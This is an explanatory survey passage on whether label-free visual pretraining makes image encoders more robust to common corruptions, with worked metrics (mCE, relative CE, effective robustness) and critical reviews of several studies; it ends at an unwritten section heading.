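# Self-supervised visual pretraining and robustness to common image corruptions

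## Self-supervised pretraining and the measurement of corruption error

Self-supervised visual pretraining trains an image encoder without human labels, on a task made from the images themselves. An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, from which a much simpler program can work out what the picture shows. For most of the 2010s, practical encoders came from supervised training, in which people named the object in each of about a million pictures and the network learned to reproduce those names. Around 2020, two kinds of label-free method began to catch up. One matches two altered versions of the same picture, and the other hides parts of a picture and predicts what is missing.

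Common image corruptions are everyday problems that degrade a picture, such as sensor grain in dim light, poor focus, fog, or heavy compression. People can still recognize a dog in a foggy photograph, but image classifiers are much worse at this. Corruption robustness is average performance across such corruptions. It differs from adversarial robustness, which is performance under the worst small change an attacker could craft for a particular network.

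The main question is whether an encoder pretrained without labels loses less accuracy under corruption than one trained with labels, when both are equally accurate on clean images. Matching clean accuracy matters because a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images usually makes fewer on corrupted ones too. Without that match, pretraining can appear to improve robustness when it has only produced a better classifier.

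### Training with and without labels

Supervised training on ImageNet, the standard collection of over a million labeled pictures in 1,000 classes, goes as follows. The encoder turns a picture into a feature vector $v$. A last layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and scores the class by the product of $w_c$ and $v$. The scores become probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label $y$:

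$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y^\top v)}{\sum_c \exp(w_c^\top v)}$$

The loss is near zero when almost all the probability falls on the right class. Training adjusts the encoder and the last layer together, picture by picture, to reduce this loss. Learning features that do not help separate the 1,000 classes does not reduce it. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) argued that one label often reduces a rich picture to a single concept.

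*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) traces contrastive learning back to experiments that kept the formula above but treated every picture as its own class, so the network had to recognize altered crops of a picture as that picture. Later researchers replaced the weight vectors with stored features of the pictures, then dropped the classes and compared pictures with each other.

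Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, gave this comparison its best-known form, SimCLR. The method takes a batch of $N$ pictures and alters each one twice at random (by cropping, color distortion and blur), which yields $2N$ views. Every view passes through the encoder and then through a small additional network, the projection head, that outputs a vector $z$. For a view $i$ whose partner from the same picture is $j$, the loss is

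$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and $\tau$, the temperature, is a constant that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. In words: among all the other views in the batch, the partner should be the most similar one.

An invented batch of two pictures has four views, so view $i$ has one positive (the other view of the same picture) and two negatives (the views of the other picture). Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the similarities to the negatives are 0.2 and 0. If the similarity to the positive is 0.8, the positive contributes 99.7% of the sum and the loss is about 0.003. If that similarity is 0.3, the share falls to 71% and the loss rises to 0.35. Real batches are far larger. Chen and colleagues used up to 8,192 pictures, which gives each pair 16,382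 negatives. MoCo, another contrastive method, draws its negatives from a stored bank of features, so it doesn't need such a large batch. Photographs of two different beagles still count as negatives, since there are no labels to exclude them. After training, SimCLR discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

Self-distillation drops the strangers. BYOL, also from 2020, trains one network to match the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from another view of the same picture. DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, keeps this arrangement and calls the two networks student and teacher. Both turn a view into a probability distribution over $K$ outputs, to which nobody has assigned a meaning. With $x$ and $x'$ as two views of one picture, the student minimizes the cross-entropy

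$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(x)^{(k)} \log P_s(x')^{(k)}$$

where $P_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $P_s$ the student's. The loss is low when the student puts its probability where the teacher does. Only the student learns from the loss. The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ follow the student's weights $\theta_s$ by the rule $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training, so that even at the start the teacher moves only 0.4% of the way toward the student at each step. The student also processes small crops that cover less than half of the picture, while the teacher receives only large ones. The student must therefore infer something about the whole from a part.

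Self-distillation uses no negative examples, so the student and teacher networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. DINO prevents this by centering and sharpening the teacher's output. Centering subtracts a running average, which keeps any one output dimension from dominating but on its own pushes the output toward a uniform distribution. Sharpening uses a low temperature, which pushes the output away from uniform. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger models that build on this design. Contrastive learning and self-distillation make up the joint-embedding methods, because both match two views of an image in feature space.

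Masked image modeling has no second view. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, presented its simplest form, the masked autoencoder or MAE. It cuts a picture into square patches, 196 of them at the usual size, and removes 75% at random. The encoder, a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches), works only on the 49 that remain. A small decoder then receives the encoded patches along with placeholders for the missing ones and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over the set $M$ of hidden patches,

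$$L = \frac{1}{|M|\,p} \sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the $p$ true pixel values of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones. The decoder has no further use after pretraining.

MAE deliberately hides three quarters of the patches, while BERT, the language model that made this kind of task popular, typically hides 15% of the words in a text. A single missing patch of sky is easy to fill in from its neighbors, but with so many patches gone, extending lines and textures is no longer enough. BEiT, a slightly earlier method, predicts discrete codes from a separately trained network instead of pixels. When He and colleagues tried both targets in MAE, accuracy after fine-tuning was almost the same (85.3% with codes, 85.4% with normalized pixels). MAE also needs little augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures on which SimCLR and DINO depend.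 It reached 84.9% with random cropping and 84.0% with no augmentation.

MAE removes patches from its training images, and the encoder receives only the remaining patches, which are clean. Noise or fog, by contrast, affects every patch. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether learning from images with missing patches makes a network more robust to these corruptions.

### Nearest neighbors, linear probe and fine-tuning

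A pretrained encoder produces features but not class labels, and there are three usual ways to make a classifier out of it. Nearest-neighbor classification stores the features of a labeled training set, finds the stored features closest to those of a new picture, and takes a vote among their labels. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbors worked best in most of their runs. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder, which means learning the vectors $w_c$ of the supervised formula while $v$ stays fixed. Fine-tuning continues training the whole encoder with labels.

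All three methods use labels, so "without labels" describes only the pretraining, not the classifier being tested. The choice of method also changes clean accuracy by a wide margin. In the comparison by Caron and colleagues, a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) pretrained with SimCLR reached 60.7% with nearest neighbors and 69.1% with a linear probe, while the supervised ResNet-50 reached 79.3% with both. DINO on a small vision transformer had a much smaller gap than SimCLR, with 74.5% for nearest neighbors and 77.0% for a linear probe.

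Which of two pretraining methods scores higher can depend on how they are evaluated, even on clean images, and this complicates comparisons of robustness. The large MAE encoder of He and colleagues, pretrained by masked image modeling, scored 73.5% under a linear probe, 81.0% when just one of its 24 blocks was fine-tuned, and 84.9% after full fine-tuning. MoCo v3, a contrastive encoder of the same size, beat MAE under the linear probe but fell behind once one or more blocks were trained. He and colleagues read this as a sign that MAE's features are strong but not linearly separable. A fine-tuned model's behavior also depends partly on its labeled training, which for the large MAE was 50 epochs on ImageNet. Caron and colleagues point out that the results of both linear probes and fine-tuning vary considerably with settings such as the learning rate.

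### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The usual test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of simulated corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each image. The table lists the types in their four groups, with the average error over the five severities for AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network used as the baseline. AlexNet's error on clean images is 43.5%.

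| Group | Corruption | Ordinary cause or effect | AlexNet error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | low light | 88.6 |
| Noise | Shot | discrete nature of light | 89.4 |
| Noise | Impulse | bit errors | 92.3 |
| Blur | Defocus | picture out of focus | 82.0 |
| Blur | Frosted glass | frosted window or panel | 82.6 |
| Blur | Motion | fast camera movement | 78.6 |
| Blur | Zoom | camera rushing toward the object | 79.8 |
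| Weather | Snow | falling snow | 86.7 |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on lens or window | 82.7 |
| Weather | Fog | fog over the scene | 81.9 |
| Weather | Brightness | intensity of daylight | 56.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting and object color | 85.3 |
| Digital | Elastic | small regions stretched or squeezed | 64.6 |
| Digital | Pixelation | enlargement of a low-resolution picture | 71.8 |
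| Digital | JPEG | lossy compression | 60.7 |

Papers don't all group the corruptions in the same way. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) classifies brightness as a digital corruption, so a "weather" average may cover four types in one paper and three in another. The types themselves also overlap somewhat, because ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image is also slightly compressed.

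CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in 10 classes that takes little compute to experiment on. Wang and colleagues count 19 corruption types because they include four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) that Hendrycks and Dietterich made for tuning methods without using the test corruptions. Results often cover only the main 15, as in *AugMix* (2019), a paper on training with mixed augmentations.

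Under the benchmark's rules, a network should not train on the 15 corruptions, and anyone who trains one on them should say so. Other distortions and ordinary augmentation are allowed. The distinction is not always clear, because Gaussian blur in a training recipe formally differs from defocus blur in the test, yet both smear fine detail.

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are all synthetic. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, such as a newly collected set of photographs. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore evidence of robustness to noise, blur and the other corruptions it tests, but only weak evidence of robustness more broadly.

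### Corruption error, relative corruption error and effective robustness

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by AlexNet's errors. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

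and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. The relative corruption error replaces each error by its rise over the clean error:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\mathrm{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}})}$$

On CIFAR-10-C, papers usually average the raw error rates without dividing by AlexNet's. *AugMix* does this, and divides by AlexNet's error rates only on ImageNet-C. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the raw average and the mCE for ImageNet-C, and warns that papers have used slightly different pipelines to produce the corrupted images. That alone makes small differences between scores from different papers unreliable.

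The two measures can give conflicting results for the same models. In a hypothetical example with a single corruption, the reference model misclassifies 44% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones.

| Model | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | Rise (points) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 44 | 80 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 24 | 60 | 36 | 75 | 100 |
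| B | 14 | 52 | 38 | 65 | 106 |

Model B makes fewer errors than A on corrupted images, so it is the better choice for a foggy road. But B is less robust by the relative measure, because its accuracy drops 38 points from clean to corrupted images, while A's drops 36. B is again more robust when measured by the share of clean accuracy it keeps, which is 56% (48 of 86 points) compared with 53% for A (40 of 76). All three comparisons are correct, so a claim that one model is "more robust at matched accuracy" is meaningful only if it specifies the measure.

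From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed in those years and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE. Architecture also matters. DenseNet-121 has a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). A study that compares a label-free transformer with a label-trained ResNet therefore changes both the architecture and the use of labels.

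Taori and colleagues dealt with clean accuracy more directly. Their example is a pair of models, one of which falls from 80% to 75% accuracy under a shift and the other from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the shifted pictures, but only because it started higher. So they first ask what accuracy under shift one should expect from a model with a given clean accuracy, and call the expected value $\beta$. Effective robustness is the surplus:

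$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f))$$

To obtain $\beta$ they fitted a straight line, on rescaled axes, through 78 ordinary ImageNet models without any special robustness training. A model on the line has $\rho = 0$. Because a method could raise $\rho$ while it lowers both accuracies, they also report the plain change in accuracy under shift that the method brings, which they name relative robustness. (It is unrelated to relative corruption error, despite the name.)

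Effective robustness depends on the line fitted to the reference models. Suppose that in the invented case the line predicts a corrupted accuracy of 40% for a model like A and 52% for one like B. A then has an effective robustness of 0 and B of −4 points. If a flatter line predicted 40% and 45%, B would have an effective robustness of +3 points. The line usually fits well for natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), a study of a model that learns from captioned pictures, cites the finding that training on a random part of the data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the model moves along the line. The evidence is weaker for corruptions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between clean and shifted accuracy over a wide range of data sets, but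 weaker ones for some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Where the reference models scatter widely around the line, an effective robustness of two or three points may only reflect that scatter.

The safest comparison is between models with the same clean accuracy. On any single corruption, the model with the lower error then scores better on every measure. The averages over 15 corruptions can still rank the models differently, because each measure weights the corruptions differently. One point of error on brightness adds 1.8 to the corruption error for that type but 7.7 to the relative corruption error, which is divided by the rise in AlexNet's error, only 13 points for brightness. One point on Gaussian noise adds 1.1 and 2.2. A model that is good at noise and poor at brightness will therefore compare better with a rival of equal clean accuracy on mCE than on relative mCE.

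### Shape bias and spatial frequency

Shape bias is the first of two further quantities used to explain why one encoder might withstand corruption better than another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis et al., 2018) recorded how networks and people classified 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape-based answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a network gives the shape class for 200 pictures, the texture class for 600 and some other class for the remaining 480, those 480 are excluded and its shape bias is 200 out of 800, or 25%. A second network with 60 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 1,200 other answers would have a shape bias of 75%, even though it recognized very few of the pictures.

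People gave the shape in 95.9% of the answers that counted, while ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%. AlexNet did so in 42.9%, although it is far less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures. These percentages show which cue a network prefers when the two conflict, but they don't measure how well it uses either.

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across a picture. In a photograph of a brick house under an evening sky, the sky fades gradually from top to bottom, which is a low frequency. The joints between the bricks alternate light and dark every few pixels, which is a high frequency. From far away, the high frequencies are lost and the bricks merge into a flat red wall. The coarse outline of the house remains, but it is less crisp because sharp edges need high frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that low frequencies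 dominate natural pictures.

The corruptions in ImageNet-C affect different frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that additive noise is relatively concentrated in the high frequencies, many blurs remove or change high frequencies, and fog and contrast mainly affect low ones. It also reports that training with Gaussian noise made networks more robust to high-frequency disturbances but less robust to low-frequency ones. mCE can therefore stay the same when a loss on fog cancels a gain on noise, so claims about robustness are easier to check when the score for each corruption is reported along with the average.

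## The case that training without labels makes features more robust

Researchers who expect label-free training to produce more robust features base their argument on the training loss. A supervised network can lower its loss with any cue that separates the classes, and once one cue is enough, there is little pressure to learn a second. If stripes distinguish zebras from everything else in ImageNet, the network can fail to learn the animal's outline, and a blur that smears the stripes removes most of the information it uses to recognize a zebra. A label-free task has no classes to separate, so a network that must pick out one picture from thousands, or fill in missing parts, has to capture more of what the picture contains. On this view, some cues to the object should survive when a corruption destroys others.

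Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, call supervised training "target-driven" and label-free training "input-driven". They compared the two on composite pictures that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training set a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane, so the digit alone was enough to identify the class. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to name the photograph in new composites that paired digits and photographs at random. With the supervised encoder, accuracy was 51.5%, about chance, which suggests that its features held almost nothing about the photograph. Accuracy averaged 86.1% for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam (a self-distillation method without the slowly updated teacher), and 79.9% for four kinds of autoencoder, networks that compress a picture and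 rebuild it.

Even when the features contained the cue, however, the classifier did not always use it. When the linear classifier learned from the original pairs, it relied on the digit, and the three joint-embedding encoders also fell to about 51% on the shuffled test pictures. Tests on ImageNet-C usually train the classifier in a similar way, on clean pictures only, so nothing in its training favors the cues that survive noise.

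Shi and colleagues also tested tissue scans from new hospitals and satellite pictures from new regions, but not noise, blur or weather. On the satellite pictures, the joint-embedding encoders lost 9.1 points on average and the supervised encoder lost 37.7, which Shi and colleagues count in favor of training without labels. But the supervised encoder started at about 73%, compared with 39% for the joint-embedding encoders, and was still more accurate after the shift (35.6% against 29.6%, each measured on the group of pictures where it did worst). The autoencoders reached only 22.8%. Shi and colleagues suspect that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on high-frequency detail, and if so, capturing more of the image does not always help.

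### Rotation prediction as an added task

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, used the zebra to explain why a rotation task might help. Stripes look much the same upside down, so finding the right way up takes some knowledge of shape. They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with broad layers, on CIFAR-10 with labels as usual. They also gave it a second output, which had to name the angle by which they had turned a picture: 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The combined loss is

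$$L = L_{\mathrm{label}}(x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{4} \sum_{r} L_{\mathrm{rot}}(R_r(x), r)$$

where $R_r$ turns the picture $x$ by the angle $r$, $L_{\mathrm{rot}}$ is the cross-entropy of the predicted angle, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

The network trained with labels alone reached 94.7% accuracy on clean pictures and averaged 72.3% on corrupted ones. Adding the rotation task raised these figures to 95.5% and 76.9%. The average gain of 4.6 points on corrupted pictures was spread widely over the corruptions, with gains of 11.6 points for Gaussian noise, 11.4 for glass blur, 8.9 each for shot noise and contrast, and 4.2 for frost. Accuracy fell only for JPEG compression, and only slightly. Since clean accuracy rose by just 0.8 points, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that testing only on clean pictures would have missed the benefit.

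The two networks differ by only 0.8 points in clean accuracy, so this is close to a comparison at matched clean accuracy, and the network with the rotation task is better by every measure in the previous section. However, clean error fell from 5.3% to 4.5%, a relative reduction of about 15%, which is close to the reduction of about 17% in corrupted error. Whether the gain counts as effective robustness therefore depends on how steeply corrupted accuracy rises with clean accuracy among ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

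The rotation task was an auxiliary loss, and the network trained with labels throughout. (Hendrycks and colleagues did pretrain on rotations alone in a different experiment, on training sets with wrong labels.) The result shows that adding a label-free task to supervised training can improve robustness, but not that an encoder trained without labels is more robust than one trained with them. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, found no such gain among ImageNet encoders other than SimCLR.

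Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, put the same kind of task into adversarial training, where a network learns from pictures that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. Their ResNet-18 averaged 78.36% on CIFAR-10-C without a label-free task. They then added rotation prediction in three ways:

| Rotated copies | Loss that guides the attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) |
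|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Label loss | 78.36 |
| Left unattacked | Label loss | 80.23 |
| Attacked | Label loss | 79.15 |
| Attacked | Label loss and rotation loss | 76.52 |

The same task raised or lowered accuracy on corrupted images depending on where it was added to the training. The gains are also small enough that they could reflect better accuracy overall rather than robustness to corruption. In networks that Kucer and colleagues trained against attacks half as strong, the first two variants also raised accuracy on clean images by 1.6 and 1.2 points, about as much as the gains on CIFAR-10-C.

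Kucer and colleagues found evidence that the 2019 result was not simply due to the extra training variety from rotated copies. Rotating the training pictures without adding the rotation loss made adversarial training worse. Solving a jigsaw of shuffled image parts also improved resistance to attacks about as much as predicting rotations did, so the benefit is not specific to rotations. However, they ran both checks on attacked pictures, not on common corruptions.

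### Frozen encoders under gamma distortion and patch shuffling

A direct test requires encoders trained without any labels. For *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, Zhong and colleagues (2022) downloaded ResNet-50 encoders that other groups had pretrained on clean ImageNet. They froze the encoders and used nearest neighbors to classify images from five smaller datasets. They measured robustness by $\Delta$, the share of clean accuracy that a distortion removes.

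The two kinds of distortion were gamma distortion and patch shuffling. Gamma distortion replaces a pixel value $x$ by $255\,(x/255)^{\gamma}$. A middle gray of 128 becomes 222 when $\gamma$ is 0.2 and 8 when $\gamma$ is 5, so pictures turn very pale or very dark. Global patch shuffling cuts the picture into squares and rearranges them, while local patch shuffling leaves the squares in place and scrambles the pixels inside each. There were six settings, made up of the two gamma values and two patch sizes for each form of shuffling.

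The table gives the average drop over these settings. Where Zhong and colleagues tested two versions of a label-free method, the table shows the one with the higher ImageNet accuracy. They call all the label-free methods in the table contrastive, though several use no negatives. Among these methods, DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV group pictures into clusters and use the clusters to match views, and Barlow Twins matches views while discouraging features from duplicating one another.

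| ResNet-50 encoder | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Drop on CIFAR-10 (%) | Drop on Cars (%) | Average drop, five datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first version | 76.1 | 31.5 | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| Supervised, second version | 75.5 | 32.1 | 53.2 | 40.7 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 36.0 |
| SwAV | 74.9 | 26.8 | 41.4 | 34.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.5 | 26.7 | 43.0 | 34.7 |
| BYOL | 72.3 | 29.3 | 42.9 | 35.6 |
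| MoCo-v2 | 71.1 | 31.3 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 43.0 | 36.5 |
| SimSiam | 68.3 | 27.8 | 41.5 | 34.4 |

Every label-free encoder loses less accuracy under distortion, on average, than both supervised ones. The best-matched pair is SwAV and the second supervised encoder on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 84.7% and 84.9%. Under distortion, SwAV averages 62.0% and the supervised encoder 57.7%, an advantage of about four points for SwAV.

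SimCLR-v2 and MoCo-v2, the two methods here that are contrastive in the narrow sense, do not share this advantage. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another set of everyday objects), their accuracy drops are within about 0.2 points of the first supervised encoder's. Their better averages come entirely from Cars and Aircraft, two collections of closely related car and aircraft models, where their clean accuracy was already low. MoCo-v2 identified 13.8% of the clean cars, while the first supervised encoder identified 26.8%. The supervised encoder was still ahead on distorted cars, with about 13% against 8%. Zhong and colleagues warn that $\Delta$ becomes unreliable when clean accuracies are far apart.

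They repeated the test with vision transformers. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, and its middle column is the average of the six accuracies they list for distorted images.

| Vision transformer | Clean accuracy (%) | Distorted accuracy (%) | Drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | 94.2 | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| DeiT, supervised | 95.4 | 71.5 | 25.0 |
| DINO | 96.7 | 76.5 | 20.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 22.9 |
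| MAE | 77.1 | 61.6 | 20.0 |

DINO and MoCo v3 beat both supervised transformers here. MAE has the smallest drop in accuracy but also the lowest accuracy on distorted images. The drops for the two supervised transformers, ViT and DeiT, differ by 7.3 points, while those for DeiT and DINO differ by only 4.1. Under the paler gamma setting, ViT lost 24.2% of its accuracy, DeiT 4.9% and DINO 4.0%. Since ViT and DeiT both learn from labels, something else in the training recipe must matter a great deal.

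Downloaded encoders differ in augmentation, training length and much else besides the objective, so this design can show that the available label-free encoders behaved differently, but not that the missing labels caused the difference. The distortions are also quite different from the weather and camera faults of ImageNet-C. Gamma distortion resembles the brightness and contrast corruptions, but four of the six settings shuffle patches or pixels. Zhong and colleagues describe applying one fixed distortion to a whole dataset. The stored neighbors would then have the same distortion as the test pictures, whereas a classifier tested on ImageNet-C has normally learned from clean ones. The drops they report would therefore measure how much information about the class survives in distorted features.

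The general pattern held after fine-tuning, with one exception. Barlow Twins had one of the smaller drops with frozen features, but after ten epochs of fine-tuning its drop was larger than the supervised encoder's on all five datasets. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the two encoders with different optimizers, so the reversal may have little to do with pretraining.

### Feature spread as an explanation

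Zhong and colleagues proposed a mechanism that fits the view well. A supervised loss pulls all pictures of a class toward one point in feature space and so erases differences among them, while a contrastive loss pushes every picture away from every other, classmates included. They measured the spread of features with

$$U = -\log \mathbb{E}_{x_0, x_1}\left[e^{-2\lVert f(x_0) - f(x_1)\rVert^2}\right]$$

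where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of a picture, scaled to length 1, and the average runs over pairs of pictures. If all features coincide, $U$ is 0. If every pair stands at a right angle, $U$ is 4. In ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, MoCo-v2 ended between 2.5 and 3, and the networks trained with labels ended between about 1.25 and 2.2. Within each class the spread grew during MoCo-v2 training and shrank during supervised training. It also shrank under SupCon, which has a contrastive loss but uses labels to treat all pictures of a class as positives. That points to the labels as the cause of the compression, since SupCon and MoCo-v2 share the contrastive form.

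Then they intervened. They trained a supervised ResNet-18 with a small extra term that rewards spread, and another with the sign reversed:

| Supervised training | Clean (%) | Gamma 5 (%) | Local shuffle (%) | Global shuffle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.18 | 72.85 | 37.85 | 39.70 |
| More spread | 94.21 | 74.47 | 42.22 | 44.34 |
| Less spread | 94.56 | 71.50 | 36.15 | 37.88 |

The networks in the first two rows have almost the same clean accuracy and share the same architecture, data and labels, so comparing them gives the best-controlled evidence in the study that richer features help under distortion. The comparison covers only one small architecture and three distortions. It also weakens the claim that robust features require training without labels, since the improved network used labels throughout and needed only a different loss.

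### Alterations to the pretraining images

In a separate set of tests, Zhong and colleagues altered the pictures before pretraining and measured how much accuracy each method lost. For these tests they trained the networks themselves, with shared augmentations, and stopped supervised training early so that clean accuracies roughly matched. When CIFAR-10 pretraining and test pictures were distorted in the same way, the supervised ResNet-18 lost 16.7% of its accuracy on average, compared with 20.3% for MoCo-v2, 21.1% for BYOL, 21.7% for Barlow Twins and 25.2% for DINO. The gap was wider on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the eight drops they list average 28% for MoCo-v2 and 11% for the supervised network (they report 6.65% for the latter in their text, which does not match the list).

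They traced much of this to the order of shuffling and cropping. A random crop of an ordinary photograph is still a plausible photograph, but a crop of a shuffled one has a different layout from the shuffled whole, and MoCo-v2 has to match such crops. On CIFAR-10 pictures cut into a four-by-four grid of squares, cropping before shuffling raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 65.4% to 77.6%, compared with 82.6% on intact pictures. Its loss as a share of clean accuracy was then about the same as the supervised network's. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) also found that SimCLR lost accuracy faster than supervised training on corrupted CIFAR-10 data.

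Changing the makeup of the dataset gave the opposite ranking. Zhong and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 training set with synthetic pictures from a generative network. Supervised accuracy on real test pictures fell from 87.8% to 80.0%, while MoCo-v2 fell from 82.6% to 82.2%. They also pretrained on a part of ImageNet in which some classes had over a thousand pictures and others as few as five. Compared with training on a balanced set of the same size, the supervised network lost 3.2% of its accuracy and MoCo-v2 lost 0.7%, although MoCo-v2 had a much lower accuracy to begin with (32.4% against 46.4%). Rare classes lost the most accuracy under supervision. A loss that does not use classes cannot directly underweight the rare ones, so the objective explains this result more clearly than it explains any result from the tests with frozen encoders. However, this result concerns the pictures a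 network learns from, not how well it recognizes blurred ones.

### Label-free ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet-C

Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, used the standard benchmark. They trained a linear probe on each of six ResNet-50 encoders using clean ImageNet pictures, then tested them on 19 corruption types at all five severities.

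| Method | Clean error (%) | Average corrupted error (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 29.5 | 70.5 | 41.0 |
| DINO | 24.7 | 71.5 | 46.8 |
| Barlow Twins | 28.2 | 73.8 | 45.6 |
| BYOL | 28.2 | 73.8 | 45.6 |
| SimSiam | 31.7 | 75.8 | 44.1 |
| SimCLR | 33.1 | 76.0 | 42.9 |

Chhipa and colleagues single out SwAV and DINO as the most robust. SwAV has both the lowest error on corrupted images and the smallest rise in error from clean to corrupted images. DINO has the largest rise of the six methods and ranks high only because it is accurate on clean images. SimCLR has the highest error on corrupted images but the second-smallest rise. Pretraining also varied from 100 epochs for SimSiam to 800 for DINO, and batch sizes from 256 to 4,096 images, so the ranking isolates the effect of the training objective no better than Zhong and colleagues' comparison of downloaded models. Architecture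 mattered again, as DINO did better with a small vision transformer than with ResNet-50 on every corruption.

Glass blur was among the hardest corruptions for all six methods, and brightness was among the easiest. At the highest severity level, the methods performed about equally badly. Error mostly rose with severity, but snow, elastic distortion and saturation caused more errors at level 2 than at level 3. For snow and elastic distortion, Chhipa and colleagues found that the level 2 images resembled the originals less than the level 3 images did, so a higher severity level in the benchmark is not always more difficult.

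They did not run a supervised encoder, but copied a supervised row from Hendrycks and Dietterich, with an mCE of 76.7. All six label-free methods appear to beat it, but the numbers are probably not on the same scale. The supervised row is divided by AlexNet's errors, while the label-free entries are almost certainly plain error rates. For example, Barlow Twins has an entry of 46 under brightness. If that were a corruption error, it would mean 46% of AlexNet's 56.5%, or a plain error of 26%, which is lower than the 28.2% error of Barlow Twins on clean pictures.

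Converting the supervised row back to plain errors reverses the comparison. The supervised network averages about 61% error over the 15 main corruptions, while DINO averages 74%. Their clean errors are nearly the same, at 23.9% and 24.7%, so by this measure the label-trained network is more robust by about 13 points. However, the two sets of scores come from different research groups, and small differences in image processing can shift ImageNet-C results. Such differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but only testing both encoders on the same files could establish its size.

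## The case that image augmentation explains the gain

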